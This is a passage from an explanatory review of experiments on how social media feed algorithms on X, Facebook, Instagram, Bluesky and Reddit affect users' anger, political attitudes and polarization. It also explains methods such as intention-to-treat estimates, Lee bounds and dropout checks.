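The effect on anger is large in standard deviations, but the average tweet in either feed expressed little anger. Most tweets weren't political, and the researchers counted these as zero for partisan attacks and for feelings about the other side, which keeps those averages low. Among political tweets, the effect on the author's anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

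Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the ranked political tweets less, though their average answer about the political ones was still about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes". Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by this measure behaviour favoured ranking more clearly than people's answers did. This fits the theory that people's impulses conflict with what they want on reflection. Another possible reason is that the ranked feed contains more tweets from strangers, and people may prefer to hear about politics from accounts they chose, but that wouldn't explain why ranked tweets did no worse overall.

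### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tested feeds built from users' answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The resulting feeds contained less anger, less partisanship and fewer attacks on political opponents than Twitter's ranked feeds.

Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the other side. A feed built from stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant to read but more one-sided. Readers' feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and Twitter's.

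With only three possible scores, many tweets tied. The researchers largely avoided the side effect by breaking ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, which sharply reduced hostile content without increasing like-minded content. But Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets for engagement. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, which might include civil tweets from the other side that users would be happy to see. It would also have to predict most answers, because it can't ask users about every post.

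Nobody used these re-ranked feeds. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes research in which people received recommendations based on either what they actually wanted or what they ideally wanted. They were more likely to choose items that matched what they actually wanted, and they enjoyed those items more. But they felt their time was better spent with items that matched what they ideally wanted, and they were more willing to pay for and return to a service that recommended them.

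A platform could also ask users directly what they value. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight to give different values, then ranked posts by those weights. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked for engagement.

### Users' values and the posts X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' general values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important they found 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

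The researchers looked at posts from accounts that participants followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They then calculated the correlation between two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to the user and one by how much the algorithm promoted them. This rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there were only three values, a user who put caring first, tradition second and wealth third would have a correlation of −1 with an algorithm that promoted wealth most and caring least.

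Posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a second study found a similar difference (−0.20 and +0.04). It isn't clear that Republicans' feeds were mismatched at all.

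Replies may explain some of this. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement. But if a system gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, as Twitter reportedly did in 2023, 93 likes would contribute 93 points and 7 replies would contribute 189, so the system would learn mainly from replies.

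Epstein and colleagues suggest two reasons why Democrats fared worse. Democrats replied to posts that conflicted with their values, which may have led the algorithm to show them more of the same. Posts that got high engagement across X also tended to fit Republicans' values better, so Republicans had less to argue with. A third possibility is that the algorithm promotes certain values regardless of what users reply to, and Republicans hold those values more strongly.

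The study has too few replies to settle this. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from only 149 participants over 24 hours. If 6.8 per cent were replies, the comparison between the parties depends on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts.

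Some support comes from X itself. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says its prediction of replies was the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Bier says X had recently boosted the reply prediction 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has not published data that would let outsiders check this, but the change means the 2024 results may not describe the current feed.

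### What people choose, receive and click in a news app

Researchers can use a platform's own records to compare the interests users select, the items the system recommends and the items users open. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) does this for a mobile news app, using 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026.

For 77 per cent of the users Park could compare, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. When Park matched users' clicks with other people's stated interests instead, the figure was still 62 per cent, because many people select and click on the same popular categories. Users' own stated interests therefore helped to predict their clicks, but raised the match rate by only about 15 percentage points.

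The recommendation list also accounted for little of what people read. Where a list for the same day was available, it contained 11.3 per cent of the articles users clicked on, compared with 9.1 per cent for a random selection from all the articles recommended to users that day. About 65 per cent of clicks came through the app's headline sections. An auditor who studied only the recommendation list would miss most of the ways users reached the news.

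Users seemed to read more narrowly than the system recommended, but some of the gap arose because they clicked on so few items. The largest category made up 37 per cent of recommendations and 69 per cent of clicks. A user with two clicks can't cover more than two categories, however broad her interests. Park corrected for this by drawing a random sample of each user's recommendations equal in number to her clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how evenly items are spread across categories, the average gap between recommendations and clicks was 0.288 before the correction. After it, the gap was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

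A different measure, the sum of the squares of each category's share, still showed narrower reading after the correction. An even split between two categories scores 0.5, and a 90–10 split scores 0.82. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, clicks scored 0.082 higher than recommendations. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could make the narrowing look negligible or clear, depending on which one they chose.

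These records can't show that the recommendations caused the clicks. They list the items the system had prepared for each user, which may not have appeared on her screen, and they don't show whether she clicked before or after the system made the list. The app also kept only the latest version of each profile, and some users may have edited their interests to match what they were already reading.

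### Asking people which kind of feed they prefer

Asking people about feeds in general is much cheaper. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 to 30 per cent, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 to 16.

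Heavy users may have come to like algorithmic feeds by using them, or people who like such feeds may use social media more. Age could also explain part of the pattern. Someone can dislike the idea of an algorithm and still like the posts it picks. Twitter users in the 2023 study didn't have to choose between two kinds of feed, and they rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher than tweets from the chronological one. A poll of this kind is therefore a poor substitute for ratings of actual posts.

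### Volunteers, desktops and flattering answers

People who agree to install tracking software may differ from other users. In the study by Milli and colleagues, people consented to take part 2,504 times, and 1,730 of those led to usable data. The participants were younger than the American Twitter users in a national survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent in the survey. When moderates were counted by the side they said they leaned towards, 77 per cent of the whole sample was on the left.

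Comparing two feeds for the same person doesn't remove this problem. If ranking raised anger by 0.3 points for left-leaning users and 0.1 for right-leaning ones, a sample that was 77 per cent left-leaning would give an average of about 0.25, while an evenly divided population would give 0.20. An auditor can correct for politics by giving right-leaning participants more weight, but can't do this for traits that nobody measured, such as how annoyed people already were with the algorithm. The French volunteers heard about their audit through newspapers, radio and adverts, and received a report on the political diversity of their feeds, which may have attracted people who already cared about the subject.

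Browser extensions also miss what people see in phone apps. If someone follows the news on her computer but reads and replies to arguments on her phone, an extension records only the news. The platform may use both in its predictions, so her replies may change the desktop feed that the auditor sees, even though the auditor can't see the replies.

People may say they want accurate, balanced news because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy hostile arguments. This bias could make ranking look worse than it is, because the ranked feed had more hostile tweets and people are probably more embarrassed about liking those. If the bias lowered their ratings of every tweet equally, it would cancel out when an auditor compared two feeds.

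In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this pressure by asking 20 young Americans to design a feed for an imaginary person. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than a feed ranked for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. The task may have revealed what they value, but people also choose differently for others than for themselves. The study excluded four people whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, so it can't show how common a mismatch is.

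None of these studies measured a lasting change in belief. Milli and colleagues came closest by asking how each tweet made readers feel about the two political sides, but they asked straight away, and the irritation may have soon faded or built up over months of similar tweets. Their comparison could also miss slower effects on both feeds, for example if people had learned from the ranking that angry tweets get attention.

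## Testing whether turning a feed algorithm on or off changes political views

A feed could change people's political views slowly over thousands of posts, and asking how they feel after each post would not reveal this. Researchers can test for it by assigning users at random to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, then surveying both groups weeks later.

### How an on-off experiment works

The researchers first record which feed each person already uses and ask about their political views. They then randomly assign everyone to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, so some people switch and others stay. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the difference in later political views between those assigned to switch and those assigned to stay is the effect of turning the algorithm on. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, the same comparison gives the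 effect of turning it off.

Ignoring which feed participants started on can hide an effect. Suppose turning the algorithm on raises support for a policy by 8 percentage points, while turning it off changes nothing. If only a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed, average support will differ by just 2 points between everyone assigned to the algorithm and everyone assigned to the chronological feed.

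The researchers also have to check who drops out. If committed Democrats quit because the algorithmic feed annoys them, the remaining participants will look more conservative even if nobody has changed their mind. One check, called Lee bounds, estimates the effect under the most extreme assumptions about unequal dropout. If 80 per cent of one group and 78 per cent of the other finish, the researchers discard the most conservative answers from the first group until it is also down to 78 per cent. They then repeat the calculation, discarding the most liberal answers instead. If the effect appears in both calculations, dropout is unlikely to explain it.

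### The intention-to-treat effect and compliance

The intention-to-treat effect compares people by the feed they were assigned, so it understates the feed's own effect when some of them ignore the assignment. An auditor can correct for this:

effect of the feed = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the algorithm when assigned to it − share using it when assigned to the chronological feed)

If 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second use the algorithm, the assignment changes the feed of 80 per cent of users. An intention-to-treat effect of 4.7 points then implies an average effect of 4.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 5.9 points, on those users.

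The corrected figure applies only to people whose feed the assignment changed, since people who refused to switch might have responded differently. It is also valid only if the assignment affects views solely through the feed. The uncorrected figure may be more useful for predicting what would happen if a platform changed its default, because some users would ignore the new default too.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

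In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested the effect of turning off Facebook's and Instagram's feed algorithms. The team included outside academics and Meta employees. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the default one.

These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But their political knowledge and how divided they were on issues did not change significantly, and neither did their affective polarization, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The changes in content may have partly offset each other, since less incivility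 could calm people while more untrustworthy content could do the opposite.

The null result is fairly precise. Cunningham (2023) puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on affective polarization at about ±0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so the experiment could have detected an effect that was quite small relative to that growth.

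Cunningham argues that the total effect of social media could still be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because the experiment changed each participant's feed but not her friends' feeds, and the average survey came only about a month and a half after the change. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, a little over half of the 40-year increase. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole increase, but for that the total effect would have to be nearly 40 times the measured one. He doubts that social media was the main cause, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not had a similar increase.

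The choice of outcomes may also explain the null result. Iyer and Schroeder (2023) explain in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...?* that attitudes on important subjects rarely respond to a short change in one source of information. Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Schroeder cite an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, which found that large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being. They recommend also asking people about specific experiences, which change more readily. They also question the use of a chronological feed as the comparison, because its effects depend on which posts it includes. A feed of friends' own posts would probably differ greatly from one that also included every post from the groups a user had joined and the pages they followed.

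### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its algorithm while the experiment was running. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that, because of the changes, the comparison group did not have Facebook's usual algorithm.

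The public knows what some of the measures did, but not all. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Under one measure, Facebook cut a post's distribution by 60 per cent if its software estimated a 60 per cent chance that the post was hate speech or incitement. The company dropped this measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. On 30 November, it stopped demoting posts with keywords related to voter fraud. The comparison feed therefore changed more than once during the three months.

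Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent in the months after the election. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain much of the difference between the feeds.

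For a rough estimate, suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Without the measures it would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The algorithmic feed would then have had 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began weeks before the election. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

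According to Jackson, the study's authors stand by their process and results, and say they had warned against simple conclusions. They did write in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers couldn't tell from this general warning that the ranking system had changed during the study. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism alongside an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. A *Wall Street Journal* report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, says the editorial accepted that the measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* continues the argument, objecting that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

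The dispute matters more for the findings on exposure than for those on attitudes. The surveys took place, on average, around election day, so measures that began then had little time to affect the answers. But Cunningham notes that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiment, so both groups may have had unusually mild feeds. That would make an effect of the normal algorithm harder to detect.

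A later study from the same collaboration has a similar weakness. It removed posts by repeat sources of falsehoods from some users' feeds and found no effect on their beliefs. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that the emergency measures had already reduced such posts in the comparison group's feeds.

Researchers can avoid hidden changes by building the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 American users of Bluesky in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Some had a chronological feed, and others had one the researchers designed to maximise engagement. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. People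 who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. However, an algorithm that researchers write may not behave like Facebook's or X's.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so outsiders could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They offered each person $2.50 to use an assigned feed and return for a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the experiment, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one.

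About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension record their feed, 89 per cent were on the one they had been assigned. If compliance was the same in both groups, the assignment changed the feed of between 71 and 78 per cent of users. The dropout rate was slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds (22.7 per cent) than among those who didn't (20.9 per cent), but Lee bounds showed that this difference did not explain the results.

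The table gives the averages at the end of the experiment. The policy priorities row shows an average score, where a person scores 100 if they prioritised only issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of people.

| Outcome | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, turned algorithm on | Started algorithmic, stayed | Started algorithmic, turned algorithm off |
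|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Turning the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to Republican policy issues by 4.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7. It also made people 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

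Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. Fully reversing the effect of turning it on would have meant a change of about −0.12, well outside that interval. The difference between the two effects is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off affected which party people supported or their affective polarization. This agrees with the Facebook and Instagram results, and it means someone could become more worried about immigration without liking Democrats any less. An audit that measured only party loyalty would have found no effect in either case.

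After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on had views similar to those of people who had used it all along. One would expect this if the algorithm had already shifted its regular users' views. It isn't proof, because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and may have differed in other ways.

### Followed accounts as a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following accounts they discover through the algorithm. Suppose a user turns the algorithm on, sees posts from a conservative activist and follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow many such accounts, so turning it off stops new suggestions but leaves those accounts in the feed.

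The recorded feeds fit this explanation. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (by 5.9 percentage points) and a smaller share from news organisations (by 15.5 points). The share of conservative posts was 2.9 points higher, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones, although the algorithm promoted both.

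The researchers also looked at what these people would see if they returned to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60 per cent. There was no such difference before the experiment.

This evidence comes from a small group, the 556 people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed. The increase in the share who followed a conservative account, from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent, amounts to about ten people.

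New follows probably don't explain the whole change in views either. Turning the algorithm on increased the share of people following a conservative account by 3.7 points but reduced positive views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. Even if everyone who newly followed a conservative account had changed their mind about him, that would explain only half of the drop. People who already followed one conservative account might have added others, which this measure would miss. But some of the effect may have come directly from the algorithmic feed, and that part could fade after a user turns it off.

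The experiment can't show whether the shift in political views fades, because no participant turned the algorithm on, then off again, and then answered another survey. In T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, a co-author of the study, says the researchers cannot claim to know how long the effect lasts, although the article's introduction calls the shift irreversible.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments where people left Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced an index of political polarization, but Cunningham points out that the index included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party, and that the effect halves without that question. The same experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization. In 2020, leaving Facebook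 seemed to reduce votes for Trump slightly, but the result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Other explanations for the X results

People who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to an algorithm than people who keep the default feed. Those in this study were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and turning the algorithm on still had a different effect from turning it off. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. Many people on the chronological feed had presumably tried the default feed and left it, so the experiment may not have been their first exposure to the algorithm. The results might not apply to someone who has just joined X.

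The group that turned the algorithm on was also small for this kind of research. In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) for the Bluesky experiment, a referee warned that feed algorithms usually affect attitudes by much less than 0.10 standard deviations, citing a study of 17,635 people that found an effect on affective polarization of 0.03 to 0.06. In the X study, the estimated effect on the combined index had to be at least about 0.085 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate would overstate it by at least 70 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, and a replication might well find a smaller effect.

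Testing several outcomes increases the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. Gauthier and colleagues report seven summary measures. A strict correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007. The combined index meets this threshold with a P value of 0.004, and the measure of attitudes to the war in Ukraine is borderline at 0.007. Policy priorities (0.016) and views on the investigations of Trump (0.026) would not meet it. The evidence for a general conservative shift is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shift on any one subject.

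The effect seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers consider the sample too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm mainly changed the views of people who were already open to conservative arguments, even though it also increased conservative posts in Democrats' feeds.

Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their users, their algorithms and the political events of the time. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes in either experiment, but Guess and colleagues had no group that turned it on. Their null result could be because the algorithm's effects persisted after it was turned off, as Gauthier and colleagues propose, or because Facebook's algorithm never had much political influence.

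The results from X may not apply to other countries or to its current algorithm. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks ranking by engagement could favour different political sides elsewhere, depending on what people post and whom they follow. Zhuravskaya says the study can't show whether X favoured conservative posts deliberately or because they kept people on the site. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that platforms change so fast that nobody can repeat these experiments under the same conditions. Instagram, for instance, made its feed much more algorithmic soon after the 2020 study. Repeated tests could at least show whether an effect keeps the same direction.

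### What a null result from switching off can show

There are several possible explanations for why switching an algorithm off might not change its current users' political views. The table compares what each explanation predicts would happen if researchers also tested switching the algorithm on.

| The algorithm's influence on views | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| It has none | No change | No change |
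| It shifts them, and the shift soon fades without it | A shift | A shift back |
| It shifts them, and the shift lasts | A shift | No change |
| It affects everyone through public debate, whichever feed they use | No difference between groups | No difference between groups |

The X results fit a lasting shift best. The Facebook and Instagram results are compatible with a lasting shift too, but also with no influence, or with an influence on public debate that reaches both groups. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't rule out that it changed its users earlier.

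Both experiments suggest that if regulators had platforms give existing users a chronological feed, any average effect on those users' political attitudes within two or three months would be small. The X study also suggests that resetting the accounts people follow might do more than changing the feed, though it did not test this.

A better test of lasting influence would start with people who are new to a platform, before its algorithm has affected whom they follow. Researchers could assign one group to a chronological feed for four months, a second to the algorithm for four months, and a third to the algorithm for two months and then the chronological feed for two months. If the third group's views still differed from the first group's at the end, the algorithm's effect would have lasted after it was turned off. Researchers could then clear the list of followed accounts for half of the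 third group and see whether those people's views moved back.

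## Testing whether changing the mix of posts or videos changes attitudes

Turning off a feed algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, as they may have on Facebook in 2020. Researchers can more easily tell what caused an effect if they leave the algorithm on and change one kind of content, such as hostile political posts.

### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

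When someone opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's server and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension can intercept the batch and send it to the researchers' own server, where a language model scores each post, perhaps for hostility. The server reorders the posts by score and sends them back, and the page displays them as if X had chosen that order. Researchers can do this without X's cooperation, but participants have to consent and install the extension.

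Scoring posts takes a moment, and a slow feed could itself put people in a bad mood, so researchers delay the control group's feed by the same amount. They can't change what people see in phone apps. They can only reorder posts the platform has already sent, so they need another source to add others. The platform's algorithm also keeps learning from what participants click on in the reordered feed, which may affect the posts it sends next.

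The alternative is to build an imitation platform, where researchers control every recommendation and have a complete record of what each person saw. They can then make changes that would be hard to make on a real platform, such as fixing the political balance of every set of recommendations. But participants have no friends, subscriptions or viewing history there, and they know they are using a website built for a study. An extension is therefore better for learning what a change would do in ordinary use.

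### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model counted how many of eight attitudes each political post expressed, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. For example, a post would qualify if it called the other party's voters traitors, told readers not to trust or befriend them and rejected any compromise.

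In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who had at least some political content in their feeds. They recorded everyone's usual feed for three days, then ran two seven-day experiments at the same time. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and added those that fitted each treated user's politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

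Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), both in a survey the day after the experiment and on question cards in the feed. On the cards, they also rated their emotions from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
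| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Both intervals for warmth after the experiment come close to zero, so neither result is very convincing alone. Together they are more persuasive, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

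The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief. In the experiment that reduced hostile content, the control group saw the question card just after a hostile post, while the treated group saw the card without the post, so some of the difference is an immediate reaction to a single post. In the survey the next day, the groups did not differ significantly in any emotion. But that survey asked how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, which may be too coarse a measure to detect a small change.

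The two treatments had similar effects, although one changed the number of hostile posts much more than the other. At the start, participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6 per cent were hostile. A 91 per cent cut therefore removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, while a 23 per cent increase added about 4. The effects may have been similar because the two treatments involved different kinds of posts. The added posts all matched the participant's politics, so they attacked the other side. The removed posts included attacks on the participant's own side, which might affect feelings towards the other party differently. The intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be a coincidence.

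Piccardi and colleagues compare the two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of the long-term growth in affective polarization in the United States. This gives a sense of the effects' size, but a survey on the day after the experiment can't show whether they lasted more than a few days.

The changes had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted what they saw. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that ranks by engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

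### Five rankers on three platforms

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether such effects last or occur elsewhere. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three of the rankers through a competition and two themselves. They randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the analysis to one of the rankers or to a control group with the platforms' usual ranking.

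The rankers defined better content in different ways. Two of them moved "bridging" posts up the feed, which had qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning. These two moved the average post by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. Diverse Approval used a language model to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post. It required a score of at least 3 for both, so a post that scored 5 for one and 2 for the other would fail.

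The next table gives each ranker's effect, in standard deviations, on affective polarization and on an index of people's experiences on the platforms. The index covers, for example, whether users had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world, and a negative number means worse experiences. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Experiences |
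|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ideologically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
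| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined fall in polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −0.05 to −0.003), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The researchers found no significant effect on news knowledge, even with Add News, or on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

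Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees, which they describe as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, whereas the gap can also narrow because people like their own party less. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, warmer feelings towards the other party and cooler feelings towards people's own party seem to have contributed about equally. If so, warmth towards the other party rose by perhaps 0.75 degrees, around a third of the earlier effect. The 1.5-degree fall is also not significant by itself, since its interval runs from about −3.0 to 0.1.

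Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, or about 11 per cent, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.20. The increase on X is surprising if X already ranks its feed to keep people there. It suggests that a platform could sometimes reduce hostility without users spending less time on it. But Add News, which had the largest effect on polarization, also worsened people's experiences the most, so a company or regulator might have to decide how much annoyance a small reduction in polarization is worth.

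### How dropout affects the results

The figure of 9,386 people overstates how many provided evidence about attitudes. The numbers fell at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Kept the extension for a week and entered the analysis | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the November election | 5,700 |
| Answered the survey before the January inauguration | 3,739 |

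Nearly half of those who installed the extension were no longer in the analysis after a week. Their leaving didn't bias the comparison between the groups, because nobody's feed changed until at least two weeks after signup, so those who left can't have been reacting to a ranker.

Later dropout could have biased the results, for example if the most partisan users found Challenging Stereotypes irritating and stopped answering surveys. Stray and colleagues removed most of this problem by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones. Some bias remains if the people who left would have changed differently from those who stayed.

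Only 53 per cent of the people in the analysis answered at least one of the later surveys, but the rate was almost the same in the treated and control groups. Characteristics such as party, education and earlier polarization also didn't predict dropout differently in the two groups. This makes serious bias from dropout unlikely, although the people who dropped out of each group could still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

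The participants may also be unusual, since the researchers had to screen more than 250,000 people to find them.

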